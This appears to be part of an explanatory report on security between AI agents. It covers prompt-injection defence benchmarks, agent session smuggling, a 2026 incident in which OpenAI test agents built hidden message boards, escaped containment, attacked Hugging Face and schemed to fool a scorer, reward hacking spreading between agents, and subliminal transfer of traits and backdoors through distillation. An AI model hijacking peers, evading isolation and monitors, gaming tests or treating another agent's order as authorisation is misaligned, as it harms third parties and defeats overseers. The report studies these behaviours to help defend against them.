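The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

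| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Sanitising | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Limited permissions | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Paul and Nandy say that the four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their own figures give a different answer. Weighting the last row by the number of routes in each category gives

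(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

and a simple average of the four categories is almost the same. The mistake makes the defences look slightly worse than they were, so it isn't self-serving, but it is a reason to be careful with the other numbers.

Sanitising, the defence the sceptic recommends, cut successful attacks through tool outputs by more than three quarters, but attacks between agents succeeded exactly as often as before. This is odd, since Paul and Nandy say they placed sanitisers at every agent boundary. They also say the length limit is meant to prevent flooding, one of the four inter-agent routes, so the average should have fallen if the limit had stopped any of those attempts. Perhaps the sanitisers didn't cover these messages in the test, or perhaps the table repeats the baseline figure. The paper doesn't explain the result. The row is poor evidence that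 guards fail between agents, but it doesn't support the claim that they work there either.

Signing and sanitising 15 messages added only about 0.2 seconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds. False alarms could be a bigger problem. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless text. If that rate applies independently to each message, a task with 15 harmless messages has about a 30% chance (1 − 0.977^15) of triggering at least one false alarm.

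### What a signature proves

Signing produced the largest improvement between agents, from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy say this is because injected instructions can't forge a valid signature. Signing would stop an outsider who slips a message into the network, but the attacker in their study controls only content that the agents read. If a poisoned filing hijacks the retrieval agent, the agent writes the hostile report itself, the software signs it as usual, and the orchestrator receives a valid signature.

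The size of the fall is also hard to explain. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents three of the four inter-agent routes, and flooding isn't one of them. If signing had stopped those three completely and left flooding at 28%, the average would have been 28/4, or 7%.

The provenance record might account for some of the difference. A receiver could refuse any message with outside content in its history, which would stop many hijacked reports. But the paper describes no such rule, and a strict one would block everything the retrieval agent sends, because its job is to read outside documents. Or the researchers may have inserted the test messages without valid signatures, in which case checking signatures would have stopped them automatically. Signatures still help to keep out impostors and to work out afterwards which agent sent what.

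The result for limited permissions is easier to believe. Paul and Nandy report that the defence blocked every attempt in their tests to use a tool outside an agent's role. Rewording the attack wouldn't get around the block, because the gateway doesn't examine the attack's text. The inter-agent rate stayed at 31%, as expected, because restricting tools doesn't stop an agent from accepting a message. An attacker can also still get an agent to misuse the tools it needs (the confused deputy problem), as Lupinacci and colleagues did with the terminal agent.

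All of these results come from fixed payloads. Paul and Nandy revised them to get past the instructions in the agents' prompts, but not to get past the four defences, and they accept that an adaptive attacker could do better.

### Agent session smuggling

A malicious agent can also spread an attack across a conversation. In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated agent session smuggling, which exploits the way agents connected through the Agent2Agent protocol remember earlier messages. The victim's agent sends a remote agent a legitimate task. Before returning the result, the remote agent adds its own messages to the conversation.

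In the first demonstration, a financial assistant asked a research assistant for a briefing on AI market news. The research assistant responded with a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant's answers revealed its instructions, its list of tools and its conversation with the user. In the second, the research assistant added "requirements" that led the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user hadn't asked for. The research assistant delivered the briefing both times, and in a normal chat product the user would have seen only the final response. Unit 42 had not found anyone using the technique in a real attack and gives no success rates.

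Signatures would not have helped, since the research assistant was the agent it claimed to be. A guard that reads one message at a time would also have trouble, because a research service could have good reasons to ask about a client's portfolio. Unit 42 suggests comparing the remote agent's messages with the user's original request throughout the session, and ending the session if they drift from it. This seems more promising than checking each message alone, but Unit 42 doesn't report testing it.

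Unit 42's preferred defence is to have a person approve sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence. This could have stopped the share purchase, but it would have done less to prevent the conversation leak unless the user had to approve every reply to the research assistant.

### What Agent2Agent and OWASP ask of developers

Agent2Agent's security rules deal mainly with identity and access. According to Red Hat (2025), a server must authenticate every request, and the sender's credentials travel in the header of the web request, outside the message. This is sensible because hostile text in a message can't change the header.

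In *A2A v1.0*, a guide to the current version, Ghumare (2026) recommends treating Agent Cards as untrusted input and explains how to sign and verify them. This version also has a formal way for an agent to pause a task and ask for authorisation. Pausing doesn't authorise anything by itself, and developers must not assume that a credential obtained for one step covers later messages in the same task. A developer could limit session smuggling by using the pause to require fresh authorisation for every purchase.

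PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07*, a vendor's summary of the entry on communication in OWASP's agentic list, recommends that agents authenticate each other, sign their messages, reject replayed ones, stick to a fixed protocol version and use registries that verify their members. These measures protect the channel and would be worth having, since Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that spoofed messages have already misdirected entire clusters of agents, but none of them would have stopped the research assistant.

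The sceptic's principle appears elsewhere on the list, under agent goal hijack. LatticeFlow AI's version of the list, published for testing, includes forged messages between agents in that risk, along with poisoned data and deceptive tool outputs. One of the controls for this risk applies to all natural-language inputs.

### How much of the objection holds

A message from another agent deserves no more trust than a web page. Developers should screen internal messages, especially since Bedrock's standard guardrails leave some of them unchecked. Screening would catch many reused attacks and add a small delay, though the false-alarm rate Paul and Nandy reported suggests that developers would need to tune the guards carefully.

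Moving existing guards between agents is not enough. If a reworded instruction gets past a classifier at one step, a second copy of that classifier will probably miss it too. A guard inside the system may also have less information than one that checks the user's input, because an orchestrator has already turned the user's request into a narrower task. Per-agent permissions avoid both problems, since they apply whatever the message contains. But they don't protect an orchestrator from a false report sent by an agent that is permitted to send it.

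## Messages with no outside attacker: the Hugging Face incident

Developers can only guard channels they know about. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged tens of thousands of messages through a service for installing software, and hundreds of the agents took part in an attack on another company. No outsider had told them to exchange messages or to join the attack.

### Notes in a software store

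The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI gave them no tool for contacting one another, but they could all install software from the same internal store, Artifactory.

Agents had started leaving notes there two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, one agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note requesting it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they did this with the shared login OpenAI had given them for installing software, without exploiting any flaw.

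In early July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. By 8 July, agents in a new round of tests were writing messages in the names of folders, which other agents could read. One agent started what became the main board by asking for ideas about a task it had judged impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

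By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI said METR's count of attackers was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had exploited software flaws to escape their containment and reach the internet.

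The agents had already worked out how to produce any flag without doing the task. But they had read the test's published paper and believed that a scorer would check how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

### What the agents told each other

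METR sorted most of that week's messages by content. About 37,400 shared information or ideas, 19,300 were questions or requests, 6,700 reported results, and 3,800 coordinated the work. Agents developed rules for telling others to hold off or for vetoing a plan, and some acted as managers. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to that agent.

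Some messages clearly changed what the receiving agents did. One agent, about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the sender had no more authority than it did.

Agents joined more often to get information about the scorer, or access to it, than because of pressure from other agents. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted such information or access, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. An agent could have several reasons. The stolen logins and working methods shared on the board seem to have mattered more than the orders posted there. METR didn't have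 time to check the classifications in detail, and the AI agents that made them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

A few agents refused to take part, and others objected to particular tactics. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea as social engineering. But of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

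On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. Paul and Nandy tested signing as a defence, but here it helped the agents coordinate an attack. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Why no filter stood on this route

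OpenAI had provided the store to hold software packages, so nobody had set up a check on messages there. Screening every tool output, as AWS advises, might have covered the lists of folder names. But most of the messages contained technical findings or requests for help, so a filter trained to find injected instructions would probably not have flagged them.

OpenAI had also switched off its cybersecurity classifiers for the test, because they would have stopped the models from attempting it. Its monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, weren't running on these evaluations either.

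Several people saw parts of the problem. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, security staff linked suspicious network traffic to agents using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents had broken into Hugging Face only about a week after it happened. By then Hugging Face had announced the breach, and OpenAI, as a customer, had asked the company whether its own data was affected.

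The table shows what OpenAI says its production safeguards would have done.

| Safeguard | How it works | OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Check requests and answers for dangerous hacking | Would have flagged the high-risk test answers |
| Production harness and system prompt | Tell the model to stay within bounds | Can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely |
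| Automatic reviewer | A second model checks actions that need extra permissions | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Reasoning monitor | Reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff | Would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach |

The first estimate is weak evidence about the messages, since the classifiers would also have flagged an agent taking the test honestly. The second and third come from preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after the incident. The reasoning monitor looks most useful against unknown channels, because it can catch an agent discussing a message wherever the message came from. However, OpenAI had used the investigation's findings to improve its monitors, so the estimate of more than a day may be optimistic.

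### A message board that nobody had to use

Preventing all communication between agents would also prevent useful collaboration. Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was not very surprised by the incident because agents often collaborate. Hugging Face hosts spaces where people's agents coordinate through a shared message board.

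OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the improvised channels grew out of this training. An agent would leave a note, often as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. Training then sometimes rewarded the collaboration. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

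Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested which models would communicate without being asked. They put five copies of a model in separate workspaces and gave each copy eight hidden mathematical functions to predict, with only eight inputs per function whose output it could look up. All five had the same functions, so they could do better by pooling their results, but they didn't know this. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents about a message board and gave them tools to use it, but didn't mention other agents or tell them to communicate.

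Each agent's score depended only on its own predictions. For each function, it was

*s* = 1 / (1 + mean squared error)

so a perfect prediction scored 1, and always guessing zero scored about 0.5.

The researchers tested 13 models from five companies. The table gives approximate results for most of them. Each gain is relative to the same model working without a board.

| Model | Messages per run | Gain in score |
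|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35 | 0.104 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29 | 0.314 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28 | 0.113 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7 | Little or none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | Little or none |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | Little or none |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |

Gemini 4 Argon's score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it, which moved it from below Sol and Astra to above both. If Argon had scored the average on every function, its mean squared error would have fallen from 0.59 to 0.06. In one run, Argon agents asked each other to save their queries and then divided up the exploration. Astra agents given the same functions shared results only after using most of their queries. Fable agents usually solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end, too late to help anyone.

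Argon was also by far the most resistant model in Google DeepMind's prompt injection tests. A model can apparently make good use of other agents' messages without being unusually easy to hijack, although the tasks in the two studies were very different.

In a second experiment, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and left a note in a shared folder that the prompt didn't mention. The note, supposedly from another agent, asked readers to post their data. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run with four or eight queries per function. Luna agents never replied, though 149 of 150 came across the note. Some Fable agents considered it irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

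An agent would have had trouble telling this note from a prompt injection, because the note was in a file the user had never mentioned and its unknown author was asking for the agent's data. The data wasn't confidential, so answering did no harm. But a thief could leave a similar note, and the experiment didn't test whether the agents would have protected secrets. The experiment also gave the agents a place to write, so it provides little evidence of how often agents would create a channel themselves.

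### Cheating that spreads by example

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up bad behaviour from one another's work. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid used programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

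The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code, marked accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up traced most of this increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

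Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads the next to cheat too. Vaid therefore planted accepted cheats in the record. A single planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

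Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent saw both the cheat and the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of 172 (34%) still cheated. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method, and that a rejection withdraws the permission but leaves working code for them to copy.

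Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not show whether any code had been accepted. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Unlike the prompts in Morris II, the code contained no instruction to copy it.

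Some of this cheating may have come from seeing honest work fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when the record was empty. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

Warnings from honest agents limited cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds. Timing mattered in small teams, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the cheat had already been accepted in the record. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to other kinds of work.

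### An attack model without an attacker

Defences at a model's input assume that an adversary sends a hostile instruction through a known channel. Hugging Face was attacked, but no attacker was sending instructions to the agents inside OpenAI, so a test that searches for an attacker's most effective string would not have simulated an ordinary agent asking for help.

The board contained many instructions, and METR says that agents may have treated other agents' requests as orders. An injection detector could perhaps have caught the six-minute deadline. It would have had less to detect in Vaid's networks, where the influence came from a neighbour's code. A reviewer that understood the task could recognise that code as a cheat, and Vaid's reviewer almost always did, but it only labelled the cheats. A guard could have removed them from the record, though Vaid didn't test whether that would stop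 the spread.

Where messages entered was unknown only in the Hugging Face incident, because both studies gave agents a place to share their work. Even after the agents in that incident had settled on a main board, they also used other parts of the store and outside services. A guard on the main board would have missed the messages sent there.

### Isolation, alignment or input security

A security engineer could reasonably object that none of this is about input security, and that the problem was OpenAI's failure to isolate the agents and the models' willingness to cheat. Much of the evidence supports this. Agents given impossible tasks were looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, and separate stores would have removed the channel they used. Most of the lessons in OpenAI's technical report are listed under security and alignment, and the company is now building more isolated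 test environments.

Isolation is the right fix for a test in which agents are supposed to work alone. It isn't enough for products whose agents need to share their work, and Gemini 4 Argon's scores show how much agents can gain from sharing. Better alignment would help in both settings, as Claude Opus 5.5 showed by reporting the faulty test. But a developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna on its own would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and might have considered it fairly safe to put in a team.

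The label affects which tests a company runs and who has to respond. A company that calls the incident an alignment failure might test models one at a time, while one that calls it an isolation failure might check the network and ignore what the agents read. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, much as developers train models to resist prompt injection. That training might have stopped the agent that obeyed "GO", but it would do less to stop one that copies a teammate's code.

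OpenAI had warnings that fitted more than one of these labels. In May, the internal team saw agents exchanging messages, and in June, the security staff were investigating network traffic. Neither discovery permanently stopped the tests. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

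## Signals with no readable instruction: subliminal learning

The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote in ordinary words, so anyone who opened the right folder could have read their messages. Models can also influence each other through text that looks innocent. This can happen in distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) to make cheaper models and to pass skills from one generation to the next. Distillation is therefore a channel between models, though a slow one.

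In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student model could pick up a teacher model's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

### Owls, numbers and a misaligned teacher

The best-known experiment went like this:

1. A system prompt told the teacher, GPT-4.1, that it loved owls.
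2. The researchers gave the teacher short lists of random numbers and asked it to continue them.
3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining replies, without the system prompt.
5. They asked this student for its favourite animal.

Students named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Favourite trees also transferred, and the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

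Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher, which gave harmful answers, and also removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but the student still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from the student's advice to a user who had had enough of her husband. The student also proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. These are selected examples and don't show how often the student answered this way.

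The researchers also tried to detect the traits in the data. Language models used as classifiers failed, and so did a model that was given the data in its prompt rather than trained on it. A content classifier like Anthropic's would do no better, because these texts contain only numbers. The second failure suggests that agents can read such data safely as long as nobody trains them on it.

The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student were the same underlying model.

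### Why one small training step carries the trait over

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, meaning that they change at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's did. Gradient descent is the usual training method, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

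Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. The teacher and student start with the same weights, and training the teacher changes its weights by Δ. On the inputs used for distillation, this changes the teacher's outputs by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that takes one small step to match those outputs changes its own weights in proportion to

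*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

To check whether this points the same way as the teacher's change, take the dot product of the two:

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It gets closer unless the teacher's training left these particular outputs unchanged.

Suppose a model has just two weights, *a* and *b*, and its output on number prompts is 3*a* + *b*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raised its *a* by 1 and its *b* by 2, which raised the output by 5. A student that starts from the teacher's original weights is then trained to match the higher output. Training increases its *a* three times as much as its *b*, because *a* has three times the effect on the output. Both weights have increased, as the teacher's did, though in different proportions and without any data about owls. In a real network, the effect of each weight depends on the starting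 weights, so a student that started from different ones could match the same outputs by moving its weights in an unrelated direction.

The theorem covers only one step of training, which in practice takes thousands. The teacher's change must also be small, because *J* changes as the weights move. In the owl experiment, the preference came from a system prompt, so the teacher's weights hadn't changed. Cloud and colleagues also got the same effect from fine-tuned teachers, which fits the theorem better.

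Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student and teacher started with the same weights, but the student trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on digits, it then recognised 55% of them on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

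At 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly in the direction that improved digit recognition. The average cosine between the two was only 0.0075, where 1 is perfect agreement, but these small pushes in a consistent direction added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the spare outputs just as well. They needed labelled digits to find that direction, so a developer who didn't know what the trait was couldn't use this as a defence.

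### What the student learns

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that also covers teachers with a system prompt. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations (the internal values it computes as it processes text) to shift its behaviour. A system prompt about cats has much the same effect as adding one particular vector. That vector also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, and a student trained on those numbers learns to add a similar vector.

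When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of its preference. The theory also predicts which traits will transfer. Of the 16 animals they tried, there were four that a steering vector couldn't make the model favour, and preferences for those four didn't transfer. A vector's effect on number sequences depends on the model, which would explain why transfer between models usually fails.

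A single steering vector doesn't seem to explain all of subliminal learning. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then had it answer unrelated everyday requests. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 60%, while the best steering vector they found reached only 49%.

A backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, also transferred from teacher to students. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students, trained only on number sequences, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names or no names. In another test, the teacher cheated at a chess game that a model can win only by hacking it. Students trained on this teacher's numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

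These results relied on favourable conditions. For the chess test and the main backdoor test, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, which carry far more information than the tokens it wrote. A company distilling its own model has those probabilities, but someone training on text from the internet usually doesn't. With only the numbers the teacher wrote, the backdoor needed 50 times as much data and never got above 17%. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible and don't estimate how often it happens in commercial training.

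### An artefact of the training method?

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The rank sets the size of the add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in 13% with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 9%.

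Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim about rank. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Penalties that kept the student close to the original model also strengthened transfer, though developers might have expected them to protect the student by limiting how much it can change.

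Full training isn't a reliable defence either. Feng and colleagues found that it could transfer the preference, though it needed orders of magnitude more data than training a small add-on did. Commercial developers often have that much data. Sensitivity to system prompts looks like the more serious limit on transfer, because a product's prompt will often differ from the one used in training.

### Transfer between different models

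Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They mostly used Pythia, a family of small open models whose versions differ in starting weights or training data order. They trained thousands of students on filtered number sequences and compared each with control students whose teachers had no added preference. The last column covers only students that beat every control, so it overstates the typical gain.

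| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control (%) | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

Chance alone would rarely have put more than 5% of students above every control, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared starting model. But it was usually much weaker without one. Dubiński and colleagues found none when they trained a Nemotron model on answers from their letter-counting Qwen teacher.

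Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, so much of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. A developer could perhaps detect that by comparing the data with numbers from a clean copy of the teacher. This check would be less useful for other models. In OLMo, only 5% to 36% of the transfer remained, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier results in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal.

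A related attack works much better across model families. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct a teacher model, based on Google's Gemma 3, to favour a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The teacher then gave short answers to everyday requests. The researchers used about 100 text patterns and a language model judge to remove answers that referred to the target, then trained GPT-4.1 and other models on the rest. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after further defences. The informed judge was told the target and how the attack worked.

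| Target | 10% of data removed at random (%) | Informed judge (%) | Every answer paraphrased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |

The informed judge flagged less than 6% of the answers for any target. Paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, though it didn't reliably stop the attack. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from judging and paraphrasing marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing.

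These answers may reveal more about the preference than the number sequences do. Feng and colleagues report that later studies found that people and language models could often identify subtle traces of the preference in the data. The informed judge did catch one answer in the pro-British data that consoled a grieving friend with "Oh, love, how dreadful." If enough such phrasing survives, the student may be learning from its meaning, which would explain why the attack works across model families. A better reader might then be able to filter out the Phantom Transfer data but not the owl numbers.

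### Countermeasures

The simplest precaution is to use a teacher and student that don't share a base model, though this would rule out much useful distillation. Mixing data from several teachers and paraphrasing the prompts can also reduce transfer, according to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026).

Paraphrasing can cause the same problem if the paraphrasing model has an unwanted trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that training on faithful paraphrases could transfer a preference even when the text contradicted it. The preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points with unrelated text and 18 with contradictory text. Selecting only safe answers may not be enough either. In *Mechanist* (2026), a Qwen model became substantially less safe after training on only the safe answers from an unsafe teacher.

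Many other defences work only if the developer already knows the trait. Egan and colleagues designed one that doesn't need this, called STIFLE. They have the teacher write data for several unrelated tasks and train a separate copy of the same base model on each. Skills vary from task to task, but the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. STIFLE looks for that common change by computing

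direction ∝ *S*⁻¹ × (average weight change)

where *S* measures how much the weight changes vary between tasks. In a simple case, this divides each average by its variance. Suppose a coding skill has an average of 10 and a variance of 25, while the trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The skill then scores 0.4 and the trait scores 100, although the trait is much the smaller change.

Developers can amplify this direction to see what it does, then remove it. In tests on one Qwen model, STIFLE identified animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance. But the method returns a direction even when no trait exists, so a person has to interpret it. A backdoor like the French one would be harder to recognise, because amplifying it might have no visible effect unless someone typed a female name.

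Developers can also test the student model after training. When Draganov and colleagues questioned pro-Reagan models directly, a judge suspected a problem in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Their audits were much less effective on backdoored models.

Provenance would help here because a developer who knows which model wrote the data can test that model, even though inspecting the data reveals nothing. It would also help against a deliberate attack that Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, described to Live Science. Someone could give a model a hidden malicious goal, publish useful training data written by it, and wait for others to train the same base model on that data. Hollinsworth thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

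### Values that spread through ordinary answers

Subliminal learning requires training, but agents can also shift each other's stated values just by reading each other's answers. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured this for 56 values from a standard psychological survey. An agent answered ten yes-or-no questions about a value after reading the answers of five other agents. The researchers had prompted some of the five to endorse or reject the value strongly. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers fitted the line

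*y* = β*x* + *c*

where *x* is the average score of the answers the agent read and *y* is its own score. If β is 0.5, raising the others' average by two points raises the agent's score by one.

The average β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. All five models tested are now old. Qwen3-8B agents held fairly firm on values such as true friendship and self-discipline, but were easily swayed on detachment and on preserving their public image. They were also easier to sway when the other agents expressed the same value in more varied ways.

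A small difference in β matters more as answers pass through more agents. If each layer of agents reads only the previous layer's answers, the straight-line model predicts that β³ of the original shift remains after three layers. That is 94% when β is 0.98, 21% when it is 0.59 and 2% when it is 0.28. Liu and colleagues tested values with these three levels of β in a layered network and, as predicted, the shift lasted longest where β was highest. An agent that also read answers from many unaffected agents passed on less of the shift.

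They then tried a more realistic pipeline in which a planner, a drafter and a reviser produced a piece of writing. Only the planner was told to promote a value, but the shift had barely weakened in the reviser's output.

Unlike the owl numbers, these answers openly express the value, so a filter can read it. But the answers are opinions, which agents often need to exchange, and no single answer has to contain an instruction. The influence comes from what the other agents did, as with the cheating that spread by example among coding agents. The main experiments measured only what agents said about their values, which may well be an imperfect guide to how they act, as it is for people.

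### Passing internal states instead of text

Agents usually pass their work to each other as text. If two agents run on the same model, a developer could instead pass on the sender's activations or its attention cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text. The receiver can then continue from those numbers without reprocessing the text.

A text filter has nothing to check on this route, because the sender passes numbers instead of text. The developer could have the sender write a summary for the filter, but the receiver would act on the numbers, which might not match the summary. A guard would have to check the numbers directly. Anthropic's linear probe does this inside Claude, but its weights apply to one model's activations and to the kinds of dangerous content in the probe's training data.

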